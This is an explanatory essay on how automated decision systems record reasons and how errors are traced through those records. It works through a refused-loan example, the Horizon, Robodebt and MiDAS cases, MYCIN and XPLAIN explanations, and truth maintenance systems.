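# How AI programs record the reasons for their decisions, and how errors are traced through those records

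## What must a program record so that a decision can be explained later?

Automated decision-making is the use of computer programs to make decisions, or to help a person make them, such as whether a bank lends to an applicant or which posts a website removes. Some of these programs apply rules that people wrote, while others use a model, a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to past examples. The applicant, an auditor, a court, or the engineer who has to repair the program may ask for the reasons for a decision months later, when the data have often changed and the bank may be running a newer version of the software. How much they can still establish depends mostly on what the program stored while it ran. Computer scientists have worked on ways to store reasons since at least the 1970s.

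Gerald Sussman, one of the inventors of the programming language Scheme, wanted "software that's accountable", meaning software from which he could get the reasons for an action, the result expected from it and the result that followed instead. *A conversation with Sussman on AI and asynchronous programming* (Lemmer-Webber, 2015) reports these remarks from memory, a couple of weeks after he made them at a party, so the wording may be inexact. Sussman had little interest in AI that runs as a black box. He granted that a running program is a black box, as a brain is, but held that people can still inspect the reasoning. He recommended propagators, a programming technique in which each value carries a note of where it came from. His talk *What, me worry?*, which has a published abstract, supports the substance more firmly. In it he argued that autonomous agents must be able to explain their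 decisions in stories that others can understand, and to answer for them in adversarial proceedings.

### A refused loan

Suppose a woman applies for a loan. The lender's program reads an income record, *i*, which lists her income as 2,000 a month. It then queries two credit registers, which are databases of what people owe. The entry in register A (record *a*) lists her debt payments as 700 a month, and the entry in register B (record *b*) lists the same figure. The lender's rule, *r*, is to refuse a loan when debt payments exceed 30% of income. Her payments are 35% of her income (700/2,000), so the program refuses the loan.

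Both registers are wrong. She pays 500 a month, which is 25% of her income, and the lender should have granted the loan.

The program did its arithmetic correctly and applied the rule as written. The error is in *a* and *b*, which are premises, meaning facts or assumptions that entered the system from outside. The program inferred everything else: that her payments are 700, that they come to 35% of income, and that the answer is no.

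### What four kinds of record would hold

A log is a time-ordered list of events. The American standards institute NIST defines it as "a record of the events occurring within an organization's systems and networks". For this loan it might have five lines, each with a time: the application arrived, the program read the income record, it queried register A, it queried register B, it issued a refusal. An engineer can establish from these lines that register B answered before the refusal went out, which is useful if the suspected fault is a lost connection, but not whether the answer affected the refusal. If the program also looked up the applicant's postcode that morning, the log would have the same kind of line for that lookup, whether or not it affected the decision.

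Provenance is the record of which sources and processing steps produced a piece of data. *PROV-DM* (2013), from the web standards body W3C, is the common vocabulary for it. It describes entities (a file, a register entry), the activities that use and produce them, and the agents responsible. For the loan, a PROV-DM record would link the refusal to the lender's assessment, the assessment to *i*, *a* and *b*, and the two register entries to the organisations that run the registers.

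Under the W3C standard, such a link requires that one thing influenced the other, but the standard doesn't specify how to determine this. If a painter mixes paint that never reaches the canvas, people would not normally say that the picture derives from that paint, even though the painter used it while working. A reader of the loan's provenance therefore learns that *a* influenced the refusal, but not by what reasoning. However, the standard also lets a record-keeper attach a "plan" to an activity, meaning the steps an agent intended to take, and the lender could enter *r* there. That would document the rule the lender meant to apply, which is usually but not always the rule the program applied.

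Provenance is most useful when data cross from one organisation to another. Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) point out in *Decision Provenance* that people usually lose sight of data at this boundary, and that a record of the whole chain would make it easier to tell a bad data source from a designer's poor choice of data or a model applied where it does not belong. In the loan case, the lender's own provenance goes back only as far as the registers, so only register A's records could show how 700 got into register A.

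A justification record is a stored link from a conclusion to the premises and the rule or component that produced it (a component being any part of the system that turns inputs into outputs, such as a program module or a model). Doyle (1977), in *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving*, used such records to pinpoint the assumptions behind any particular belief held in a program. In a later paper Doyle described them as records of inferences or computations, with which a system can trace the consequences of a change. For the loan there would be four:

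| Conclusion | Rests on | Produced by |
|---|---|---|
| Payments are 700 | *a* | reading register A |
| Payments are 700 | *b* | reading register B |
| Payments are 35% of income | *i* and "payments are 700" | division |
| Refuse the loan | "payments are 35% of income" | rule *r* |

The figure of 700 appears twice because either register entry is enough to support it. So if register A corrects its entry and the lender only drops *a*, the refusal still stands because of *b*. A list that only names *a* and *b* as sources does not show that either is enough on its own.

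An explanation is an account of a decision, written for a particular reader and usually selected from the record. In *Is Explanation the Real Key Factor for Innovation?*, Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues use the example of a cash machine to show how much the reader matters. A customer types "one hundred" instead of "100", and the component that converts text to numbers fails. It can report only that it found a letter at the start of the text, which is correct but helps no one. The component that deals with the customer has the context to turn this report into a useful explanation, that the customer should enter digits.

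The details a lender includes in its explanation can determine whether a refused applicant discovers a mistake. If the lender writes only that her debt payments are too high for her income, she may well believe it. If it instead writes that registers A and B list payments of 700 a month, against a limit of 30% of an income of 2,000, she can see that the payment figure is wrong and knows where to complain.

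A third possibility is a counterfactual explanation, which names the change that would have reversed the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers these explanations the closest to what a rejected applicant can use, and also the most useful to anyone who wants to game the model. Here the lender could write that she would have got the loan with payments of 600 or less, or with an income of at least 2,334. Since she pays 500, she would notice that something was wrong, but not where the error was. If the lender had instead advised her to cut her payments by 100 a month, she might have done so needlessly.

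The wording of the reasons matters as well as their selection. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), an expert study of explanations under European data protection law, includes a sample rule that puts an applicant in the "bad credit class" because, among other conditions, her checking account is at or below 0.16. The matching counterfactual is a checking account above 0.50. An applicant would have difficulty comparing 0.16 with anything on her bank statement. The study asked experts whether such an explanation would let a person contest the decision.

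The table sets out what a reader could learn about the loan from each record alone.

| | What happened? | From what? | By which rule? | In the applicant's words? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Each step, with its time | Only which records the program read | No, unless a programmer chose to log it | No |
| Provenance | The steps that led to the refusal | *i*, *a* and *b*, and who supplied them | Only if the lender entered *r* as the plan | No |
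| Justification record | The inferences, without their times | *i* with *a*, or *i* with *b* | Division, then *r* | No |
| Explanation | The refusal | Whatever the writer selected | Whatever the writer selected | Yes, if well written |

The same stored data can serve several of these purposes. Open Provenance's *Provenance-based Explanations for Automated Decisions* demonstrates this with a loan scenario developed with the UK's data protection regulator. The software uses the recorded provenance to generate explanations for different readers. One, meant for the lender's managers, lists the data engineer who selected the data file and fitted the model, and the manager who approved the result. Another gives the system's accuracy, 79.58%. Neither would interest most applicants. King's College London's *cracking the black box*, which describes a provenance graph for a hypothetical lender, calls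 the full record information overkill.

An explanation can use only the information that the program recorded. *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* (2022) therefore has designers specify the explanations they will need, then make sure that the provenance contains enough detail to support each one, in patterns that later queries can find.

### The minimum contents of a usable record

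*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) gives the fullest guidance on what to record, and borrows from the way English courts review decisions by public bodies. It recommends keeping a record of a model's inputs and outputs, time stamps, version numbers, exceptional events and the part that people played. Elsewhere it adds the inferences drawn along the way and the origin of the data. Applied to the loan, this gives seven items that the lender would have to keep so that a stranger could reconstruct the refusal a year later.

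- The input values as they stood at the time. If the lender stores only a pointer to register A, and the register later corrects its entry to 500, an auditor who follows the pointer finds a ratio of 25% and a refusal that makes no sense. W3C notes the same difficulty for a weather report whose source data change daily.
- The source of each value. Without it nobody knows which register to ask for a correction.
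- The version of the rule or model. If the lender has since raised its limit to 40%, a ratio of 35% now passes.
- The intermediate conclusions, here the payments of 700 and the ratio of 35%. Anyone can redo a division, but where a model produced the intermediate figure, a reviewer would need that same model to get it back.
- The output: refused.
- The time of the decision, and the time at which someone wrote the record. A record that a clerk composes after a complaint may be accurate, but a reader has no way of telling it from a rationalisation.
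- Any human action. A clerk may have typed in the income, or a loan officer may have looked at the program's advice and overruled it.

The record of who made a decision is easy to lose, because the final answer looks the same whether it came from a person or a program. For one loan in the demonstration, Open Provenance records the program's recommendation, with its estimated probability that the lender will have to write the loan off, separately from the human decision that followed. A credit-card refusal in the same collection is labelled as an automated decision, with start and end times for the assessment.

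Cobbe and colleagues say the record must show what actually happened, because daily practice drifts from what manuals and specifications describe. They also want records of a decision's consequences, which is similar to Sussman's wish to compare the expected result with the actual one. They warn against keeping everything, since that endangers people's privacy and can leave a reviewer with too much to search.

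Seven items may still be too few. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) proposes ten questions that a record of a decision must answer, and tests each by asking what a reader could no longer do if the answer were missing. Several are missing from the list above: what the decision does not establish, which conditions must continue to hold for it to remain valid, whether anyone can derive it again, and where to challenge it. These seem worth adding. For example, a refusal under *r* does not establish that the applicant is a bad payer, but another lender who sees it could easily read it that way. I am more hesitant about Brandes's exemption that an ordinary event log is enough where nothing was unsettled. Nobody disputed the figure of 700 when the lender's program ran, so the exemption might have applied to that decision.

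Brandes considers an ordinary event log enough where nothing was unsettled. That exemption is harder to accept because it would cover the lender's decision, since nobody disputed the figure of 700 when the program ran.

A form with all these fields does not guarantee a usable record. The automatic check in Brandes's own record format accepted a test record in which all 19 fields that answer the ten questions were empty. Brandes also examined 25 real notices, one from each of 25 online platforms, that gave reasons for restricting content or accounts under European law. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule, and one had the French word for "empty" in the required field for the facts. The sample is small, and a language model coded the notices before Brandes checked the coding, but it shows that people fill in required fields without answering the question.

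### Explaining a decision and justifying it

"Justification" has two senses. In a justification record, it is Doyle's technical term for the link between a conclusion and its premises, whether or not the premises are true. In everyday use, justifying a decision means showing that it was right, or at least lawful and fair. A complete record explains a decision, and it may also provide proof that the decision can't be justified in the everyday sense.

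Suppose that *r* had refused every applicant of a certain ethnic origin. The record would hold the applicant's origin, the rule and the refusal, which would fully explain the decision and also be the best evidence in a discrimination case. According to Cobbe and colleagues, English courts that review public bodies mostly ask whether the process was sound, for instance whether the body relied on irrelevant or inaccurate information, rather than whether the outcome was the best one. To check this for an automated decision, a reviewer needs the inputs and the designer's choice of factors, but often doesn't need an account of the model's inner workings.

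A record can expose a misapplied rule in the same way. In an example Brandes constructed, a program is supposed to flag changes to a clinical trial's registered plan only if they were made after the trial began enrolling patients. The record lists a start date later than the change, and it shows that the program read this date but flagged the change without comparing the two dates. The record passes every automatic check because its fields are full and consistent, but a reader who applies the stated rule to the listed evidence will see that the change should not have been flagged.

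Deliberate falsification is harder to find. In another of Brandes's examples, someone rewrites a dissenting vote as agreement. The altered record again passes every check, and a careful reader finds nothing wrong with it. The only way to discover the change is to compare the record with one that the decision-maker did not write, such as the voting platform's log.

Finding the error in the refused loan also requires outside evidence, although nobody has falsified anything. The lender's record is accurate throughout, and registers A and B did each list payments of 700. An auditor could repeat every step and arrive at the same refusal. Someone has to compare the applicant's bank statements with *a* and *b*, which the record shows are the entries to check.

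## What goes wrong when a database entry has no recorded reason?

The refused loan applicant could trace the error because the lender's record named the register entries behind the refusal. The British Post Office, Australia's welfare agency and Michigan's unemployment agency accused large numbers of people based on much weaker records. Each agency treated a computer-generated entry as proof that somebody owed money or had committed fraud, and the accused could seldom see how it had been produced.

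All three systems followed rules that people had written. None used machine learning, so the difficulty of interpreting machine-learning models did not contribute to the harm.

### Horizon: shortfalls in British post offices

Subpostmasters are self-employed people who run local post offices under contract. From 1999 the Post Office had them keep their accounts on Horizon, a system supplied by the computer company Fujitsu. Horizon added up the transactions at the counter and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. If the subpostmaster counted less than that, Horizon showed a shortfall, and the Post Office demanded the difference. The calculation therefore depended on every transaction in the period, and a single false one was enough to create a shortfall.

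In 2015, a subpostmistress at Dalmellington in Scotland entered a delivery of £8,000 in cash, and when the screen did not clear, she pressed the key again. Horizon recorded the delivery four times, so the accounts showed £24,000 that had never existed. Fujitsu then looked for similar duplicates and found 112 at 88 branches, going back to 2010.

An engineer could work out such causes from Fujitsu's archive of audit data and its support staff's log of known errors, but subpostmasters could not consult either. The Post Office could request extracts from the archive. However, the Court of Appeal found in *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021) that the Post Office had often prosecuted people without obtaining the audit data or disclosing it to them.

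Some of the data that investigators used were misleading. At Lepton in Yorkshire, Horizon automatically cancelled a £76.09 bill payment after a communications failure, but the usual data attributed the cancellation to the subpostmaster, who denied making it. Helen Rose, a Post Office analyst, established the true cause in 2013 with a Fujitsu engineer's help. Fujitsu's staff could also insert, change or delete transactions in a branch's accounts remotely. In the early version of Horizon, some of the inserted transactions appeared to be the subpostmaster's own, and the Post Office denied for years that remote changes were possible.

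In a theft case, the prosecutor normally has to prove that money is missing. The Post Office offered Horizon's figure as proof. According to the Court of Appeal, the Post Office had in effect tried to reverse the burden of proof, because a subpostmaster who doubted the figure had to find the fault in a system whose records other people controlled.

The error came to light when Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster, and 554 others sued the Post Office. Their expert witness read the error logs, which the Post Office had at first resisted handing over, and a former Fujitsu engineer testified about remote changes. In *Bates v Post Office (No 6)* (2019), the High Court ruled that bugs had caused shortfalls and that the early version of Horizon was not remotely robust.

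The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports more than 900 convictions between 1999 and 2015. An Act of Parliament quashed them all in May 2024. But Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, which discusses the Post Office's own prosecutions, gives over 700. Many more people lost money, businesses or homes without being convicted. The public inquiry into Horizon put the number eligible for compensation at about 10,000 in July 2025, and considered it a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves because of the shortfalls.

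### The presumption that computers work correctly

English criminal courts presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 previously required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that nobody had used the computer improperly, that it had been operating properly at all material times, and that any faults had not affected its output. Baroness Chakrabarti summarised these conditions in a House of Lords debate in February 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

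Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, which reviews English law. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, published on Bentham's Gaze, explains that section 69's requirement had become a burden as the volume of computer evidence grew. The repeal took effect in 2000, the year prosecutions based on Horizon began. The Post Office had argued for the change, according to Solicitors Journal.

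People who have followed the scandal disagree about how much the presumption contributed. Probable Futures, a group of academics, argues that the burden should shift to the prosecution because subpostmasters could not rebut the presumption. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says its author, who shares many of the reformers' concerns, knows of no case in which anyone quoted the presumption against a subpostmaster. Both may be right, since a presumption can affect a trial that never mentions it. A prosecutor who expects no challenge has little reason to collect evidence that the software works. However, the Court of Appeal mainly criticised the failure to investigate and disclose, which the presumption did not excuse.

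Section 69 would probably not have protected subpostmasters either. In *R v Shephard* (1993) the House of Lords accepted a store detective's testimony that the shop's tills had given no trouble. If a court had accepted similar evidence about Horizon, a Fujitsu employee could have vouched for the system in general without anyone examining the branch's transactions.

Chakrabarti's amendment would have restored section 69, but she withdrew it, hoping the government would offer an alternative. When the Lords debated the matter again in March, Baroness Kidron asked how someone accused because of a glitch could make their case without proper access to the system, according to Parallel Parliament's transcript. She also complained that the planned change to court rules was a quick fix that left the presumption alone. According to the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026),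 the committee approved draft amendments for ministers to discuss with the peers, after considering the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked. None of these steps repealed the presumption, which appears to have remained law in October 2026.

The Post Office is contesting appeals over Capture, a program that some branches used before Horizon. Capture came on floppy disks and ran on separate computers. Lord Beamish told the Lords that the Post Office at first claimed to have no information on it, so campaigners had to piece together the details from people who came forward. By May 2026, the body that reviews possible miscarriages of justice had sent two Capture convictions and one based on another early system to the Court of Appeal, as reported in Computer Weekly's *Post Office chair defends ‘inappropriate and harmful’ position on Capture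 appeals*. The review body was considering around 30 more. One appellant, Patricia Owen, has died.

### Robodebt: debts created by averaging

Australia pays working-age benefits by the fortnight, and the amount depends on what a person earned in that fortnight. The tax office holds earnings totals for much longer periods, often a whole year. From 2015 the welfare agency ran a scheme, later known as Robodebt, that compared these totals with the fortnightly earnings. If they did not match and the person supplied no payslips, the program divided the total evenly across the fortnights and recalculated the benefit as if the averages were the real earnings. It then entered any difference as a debt.

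Suppose, to simplify, that the benefit is $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100. A student earns $1,600 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year and claims nothing. For the other 13 she has no work and claims the full $500. Her employer keeps her on its books all year, so the tax office has one figure for her annual earnings, $20,800, which averages $800 a fortnight over the year.

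| In each fortnight on benefit | Actual | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $0 | $800 |
| Reduction in benefit | $0 | $350 |
| Benefit due | $500 | $150 |
| Benefit paid | $500 | $500 |
| Overpayment | $0 | $350 |

The program multiplies $350 by 13 and enters a debt of $4,550, although she owes nothing. Averaging would have been accurate if she had earned $800 every fortnight, but people with steady incomes are less likely to need benefits for part of a year.

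The agency had no evidence that she had earned money in the particular fortnights listed in the entry. Before the scheme, its staff would often ask employers for the missing details. Under Robodebt they passed that work to the recipients, who might have to find payslips from several years earlier, sometimes from employers that had closed. But the law required the government to establish that a debt existed.

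Recipients and their lawyers exposed the error by challenging individual debts. In November 2019, in the Federal Court case *Amato v Commonwealth*, the government conceded that averaged income alone could not establish the debt claimed from Deanna Amato. The same court approved a settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* (2021), where the judge put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this.

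### MiDAS: automated findings of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. The system searched for discrepancies between what employers and claimants had reported, and until 2015 it could issue a finding of fraud with no human involvement. A finding of fraud means that the claimant not only owes money but intended to deceive. Michigan then charged a penalty of up to four times the disputed benefit, and the agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

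In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, claimants who sued the software's suppliers described how it worked. The program spread a worker's earnings evenly over a quarter of the year, much as Robodebt spread them over a longer period, so it could assign income to weeks when the person had no job. It then sent a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. A claimant who did not reply within ten days could be found to have committed fraud. The notices did not explain what had aroused suspicion.

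The entry contained a conclusion about someone's state of mind, and the only support for it might be a mismatch in earnings and an unanswered form. The agency was supposed to prove intent, but in practice the claimant had to disprove it, often after the deadline for an appeal had passed.

After lawsuits and pressure from politicians, the agency re-examined 22,427 findings that the program had made alone and reversed 20,965 (93%). It reversed about 44% of cases in which employees had also played some part, so human involvement helped but was a poor safeguard. Estimates of the number of people falsely accused reach about 40,000.

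### What a recorded reason would have been used for

The most immediate use of a recorded reason is to correct the entry. At Dalmellington, someone who could see four deliveries with the same identifier would know to remove three of them, reducing the branch's expected cash by exactly £24,000. With only a shortfall of £24,000 to look at, they could demand the money or write it off, but would have no grounds for either. Similarly, a clerk who saw "$800, inferred from an annual total" beside each of the student's fortnights would know which figures to replace with those from her payslips.

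Like the refused loan applicant, the accused person needs the reason to contest the entry. With one bank statement, the student could refute a claim that she had earned $800 in the first fortnight of March, but not a demand for $4,550 that gave no reason. Some subpostmasters paid shortfalls from their own savings, believing they had made a mistake somewhere.

Recorded reasons also help with repairing the system. Once Fujitsu knew how one duplicate had arisen, it could search for others with the same pattern. In 2020 the Australian government agreed to refund an estimated 470,000 Robodebt debts based wholly or partly on averaging, which it had to separate from debts based on payslips or employers' figures. An agency that stores only the amount of each debt would have to reopen every file to tell them apart.

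The last use is to assign liability. At Lepton, who might be held responsible depended on whether the subpostmaster or the program had cancelled the payment, and the standard data identified the wrong one. A record that separates actions at the counter from automatic ones and from remote changes by Fujitsu's staff would help a court decide whether to hold the subpostmaster, the supplier or nobody liable. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, note that when a record is missing, American courts can already draw conclusions against the party that could have provided the information, or hold that party liable for unreasonable record-keeping. Gaps in the evidence instead counted against the subpostmasters.

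### Testing outcomes instead

Some researchers think it is a mistake to demand reasons for individual decisions. In *The fallacy of inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) argues that a right to an explanation does not address effects on whole groups, such as discrimination, and does little to change the balance of power between a person and the organisation that runs the system. A plausible explanation may even make a bad system seem credible. Kroll would instead have organisations publish a system's assumptions and their reasons for thinking it adequate, then test it in the real world, and would consider it malpractice to deploy an inadequate system.

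Doshi-Velez and colleagues accept part of this argument. They point out that some subtle errors and some forms of discrimination show up only in aggregate. A lender might have an acceptable reason for every refusal and still approve more men than women with similar finances, which nobody could discover from one applicant's file.

Outcome tests would have helped in Michigan. If the agency had picked 100 of the program's fraud findings at random in the first month and investigated them by hand, it could have expected to find about 93 wrong. Kroll's demand for published assumptions also applies well to Robodebt, which assumed that people on benefits earn the same amount every fortnight. Few people would have defended that assumption in writing.

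Aggregate figures for Horizon were also available, but they were harder to interpret. Mayer Brown compares the 900 or more convictions from 1999 to 2015 with 90 in the preceding 11 years, and most of those 90 came after Horizon was first used in 1996. A sceptic would see the rise from about 8 convictions a year to more than 50 as a sign of faulty software, but a Post Office manager could just as easily have concluded that the new system was catching thieves whom paper accounts had missed. Any count of debts or frauds detected is ambiguous in the same way, because a program that falsely reports them will appear to perform well. To find out which explanation is right, somebody has to investigate what caused particular shortfalls.

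The Michigan test also depended on being able to establish the truth about single cases, since the 93% figure came from employees going back through the files. The agency did not reverse 1,462 findings, and no error rate could have shown which ones they were. As Doshi-Velez and colleagues write, statistical evidence cannot assign blame or innocence in a particular decision. Parliament avoided this difficulty with Horizon by quashing the convictions as a group, and the government accepted that this might clear some people who had in fact stolen. That was probably the right choice after such a long delay, but it is a remedy for when case-by-case review has failed.

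A harder objection to relying on records is that people often had them and did nothing. Fujitsu's staff logged errors in Horizon while the Post Office was telling courts that the system was sound. In Australia, government lawyers warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be lawful. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled in several cases in 2017 that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government did not appeal or change the scheme. Other recipients could not cite the rulings because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level.

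Outcome tests can fail in the same way, since an organisation that ignores its own error log can also ignore its own error rate. In Britain, the situation changed when people outside the organisation obtained the records and put them before a judge. In Australia, a court challenge to a single debt forced the government to defend its method. These cases support giving the affected person and an independent reviewer access to the record, and publishing test results, rather than preferring one kind of evidence. The two kinds also work well together. In some American discrimination cases, statistics showing that a process disproportionately excludes one group are enough to require the decision-maker to explain itself.

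### The standard that applies to people

If programs should give reasons, the remaining question is how often and in how much detail. Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend that, for now, the law should hold AI systems to roughly the same standard as people. An organisation should not be able to use AI to avoid explaining a decision that a human decision-maker would have to explain. But they see no reason to require explanations from a machine when a person would not have to give them, and their example is requiring a toaster to explain why the bread is ready.

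When the law requires people to explain a decision, they mostly have to say which factors mattered, whether a different value for one factor would have changed the result, and why two similar cases came out differently. An engineer can often answer these questions about a program by changing its inputs and running it again, without revealing how it works inside. The paper therefore argues that explanations at this level are usually feasible, though sometimes expensive.

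Robodebt shows a limit of this method. An engineer who varied the student's annual income would find that the debt rose and fell with it, and could correctly report income as the main factor. Using income to decide benefits is lawful. The fault was that the agency had inferred the fortnightly figures instead of obtaining them, and only a record of where those figures came from would reveal this.

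People and programs also differ in when they can give reasons. A doctor who gave no reasons for a diagnosis can usually offer some later if a patient sues, although Doshi-Velez and colleagues warn that people's later accounts are often inaccurate. A program can supply its inputs and intermediate steps exactly, but only if a designer arranged in advance to store them.

People normally demand an explanation only when they have some reason to suspect an error. A subpostmaster with an unexplained shortfall had a suspicion, but needed the audit data to support it. If the Post Office had waited for a well-founded complaint before keeping those data, the data would have been gone before anyone could make such a complaint. A legal duty to explain can reasonably depend on the circumstances, as it does for people, but the decision to store the inputs has to come before anyone knows which entries are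 wrong.

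## How does a rule-based program explain and withdraw its conclusions?

Long before Horizon, Robodebt and MiDAS, programmers had worked out how a program could show users which rules led to a conclusion. Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford University built the best-known example, MYCIN, in the 1970s to advise doctors on which bacteria were probably causing an infection and which antibiotics to prescribe.

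### WHY and HOW in MYCIN

MYCIN was an expert system, a program that applies rules collected from specialists. Each rule listed conditions, a conclusion, and a number for how strongly the conditions supported that conclusion.

MYCIN worked backwards from its goal. To choose a drug, it had to identify the organism, so it looked for rules that would do this and tried to establish whether their conditions were met. If a condition was itself the conclusion of another rule, MYCIN tried that rule next. It prompted the doctor for laboratory results and other facts that it could not infer. At any moment it was partway along a chain of rules, which it stored.

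In a simplified example, suppose a MYCIN rule treats an organism's being rod-shaped, Gram-negative (the result of a staining test) and anaerobic (able to grow without oxygen) as evidence that it is the bacterium *Bacteroides*. MYCIN already has the shape and the stain, and prompts the doctor to enter whether the organism is anaerobic. If the doctor types WHY, MYCIN displays the rule, marks the two conditions already established, and shows that meeting the third would point to *Bacteroides*. If the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN moves one rule up the chain and shows that the organism's identity is needed to decide what the treatment must cover.

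HOW traces the reasoning in the other direction, from a conclusion back to its support. If the doctor asks how MYCIN established that the organism is rod-shaped, the program reports that the doctor entered this earlier. If a rule had supplied the shape, MYCIN would have displayed that rule, and the doctor could have asked HOW about each of its conditions.

The applicant could trace the refused loan in the same way, with three HOW questions. If the applicant asked HOW about the refusal, the program would show rule *r* and the ratio of 35%. If asked about the ratio, it would show the income and the payments of 700. If asked about the payments, it would show the two register entries, which are the false premises.

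### The reasons behind a rule

A doctor may accept that MYCIN applied a rule and still wonder whether the rule is sound. Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, argued that such programs could describe what they had done but could seldom show why it was reasonable. A programmer needs the reasons for a rule while writing it, but the program can run without them, just as a cook can bake a cake without knowing what the baking powder is for.

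Swartout worked on the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, an MIT program that recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. The program explained itself by translating its code, and a trace of what it had run, into English. This guaranteed that the explanations matched the code, whereas explanations a programmer writes separately may stop matching if someone later changes one without the other.

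The translations were hard to follow, though. For a patient with the thyroid condition myxedema, the program listed four steps. Three updated lists that the program kept for its own use, and the other set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. A doctor could guess that the program was lowering the dose, but not why myxedema was a reason to lower it.

In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and junior doctors run the program and ask questions aloud. One asked why it recommended a temporary reduction in the digitalis dose. Swartout himself had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to the drug. The trials were informal and he did not analyse them statistically, but this question could not have been answered from a trace.

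His solution, XPLAIN, was to have a second program write the advisor and keep a record of how it did so. XPLAIN had five parts:

- The domain model held facts about causes. Low potassium, for example, makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to a dangerous rhythm called ventricular fibrillation. Too much digitalis has the same effect.
- The domain principles held general methods. One was that if a finding in the patient adds to a harm that the drug can also cause, the program should check for the finding and give less of the drug.
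- The writer searched the model for facts that fitted a principle. Low potassium and high calcium both fitted this one, so it wrote a check for each.
- The refinement structure recorded this work as a tree. At the top was the goal of administering digitalis. Below it came narrower goals such as anticipating poisoning, and at the bottom were basic operations such as multiplication.
- The English generator turned the relevant part of the tree into an answer.

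When a user asked the old advisor why it needed the calcium level, it replied, much as MYCIN would have, that it was beginning therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. Asked why it needed the potassium level, XPLAIN's version gave the causal chain from low potassium to ventricular fibrillation, added that digitalis acts in the same way, and concluded that it would reduce the dose if potassium was low. When the user then asked about calcium, it gave a shorter answer noting the similarity to potassium.

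Swartout attributed the improvement to the stored tree, because the routines that produced the English had changed little. His evidence is a set of sample answers from a system that covered three sources of sensitivity and rewrote major portions of the advisor. It shows that the method can work, but not that doctors made better decisions with it. XPLAIN's justifications depend on the accuracy of the domain model. If a specialist had entered a false cause, the writer would have written a check for it, and the generator would have justified that check as fluently as a correct one.

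William Clancey found the same gap in MYCIN when he used its rules to teach medical students. As Swartout notes, Clancey concluded that the knowledge in rule-based systems is often too "compiled" to explain, meaning that the person who wrote a rule recorded only the result of a line of reasoning. One MYCIN rule advised against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The rule did not include the reason, which is that tetracycline binds to calcium in growing teeth and can stain them permanently. A doctor treating a child with a life-threatening infection would need that reason to judge whether the risk of stained teeth was acceptable.

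Clancey also found knowledge hidden in the order of a rule's conditions. One rule tested whether the patient was an adult before it tested for alcoholism, so that MYCIN would not ask about a small child's drinking. The rule's author understood the reason for this order, but a student who read the rule would see two unrelated conditions.

Robodebt had a gap of this kind. A complete trace would have shown the program dividing annual earnings by the number of fortnights, but not the underlying assumption that people's incomes were steady. A design record like XPLAIN's would have had to include that assumption.

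### What happens when a premise is withdrawn

The links that explain a conclusion also show which conclusions to reconsider when a premise turns out to be false. Without them, a program can only start over or keep its old conclusions.

*Truth Maintenance* (McAllester, 1990) traces the standard solution to Jon Doyle's 1978 master's thesis at MIT. Doyle assigned the job of keeping his justification records, which appeared in the loan example, to a separate module called the truth maintenance system. He published the full account in 1979. He later called "reason maintenance" a less deceptive name, and it is more accurate, because the module tracks whether a belief has a reason but cannot check whether the belief is true.

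As de Kleer (1986) explains in *An Assumption-based TMS*, the main program draws the inferences and reports each one to the module. The module creates a node for every statement and stores each inference as a justification of the node it supports. A node is "in" if it currently has a valid justification and "out" if it has none. Out does not mean false. If the node "payments are 700" is out, the program currently has no conclusion about whether the applicant pays 700.

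A justification has two lists, an in-list and an out-list. It is valid when every node on the in-list is in and every node on the out-list is out. The out-list lets a program use an assumption until something contradicts it. In the loan example, the justification for "payments are 700" from register A could have *a* on its in-list and "someone disputes *a*" on its out-list. The lender then relies on the entry until a clerk records a dispute.

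Suppose the applicant brings in her bank statements and the clerk records that she disputes *a*. This invalidates the justification from register A, and the module takes the following steps.

1. It follows the links forward and sets aside every conclusion that rested on this justification, directly or through other conclusions. These are the payments of 700, the ratio of 35% and the refusal.
2. For each of them, it looks for a valid justification that does not depend on anything still set aside. It finds the one from register B, so "payments are 700" is in again.
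3. With the payments restored, the ratio has a valid justification, and so does the refusal.

If the clerk then records that *b* is disputed, the module repeats the procedure, finds no remaining support for the payments, and marks all three conclusions out.

| Node | At first | After a dispute of *a* | After a dispute of *b* as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments are 700 | In, because of *a* | In, because of *b* | Out |
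| Payments are 35% of income | In | In | Out |
| Refuse the loan | In | In | Out |

Setting everything aside first prevents circular reasoning. Suppose the lender's program can also multiply a ratio of 35% by an income of 2,000 to infer payments of 700. After both disputes, the payments and the ratio would support each other. Each justification would look valid on its own, and the refusal would survive with no evidence behind it. Doyle's system rules this out by requiring every chain of support to end in something outside the loop.

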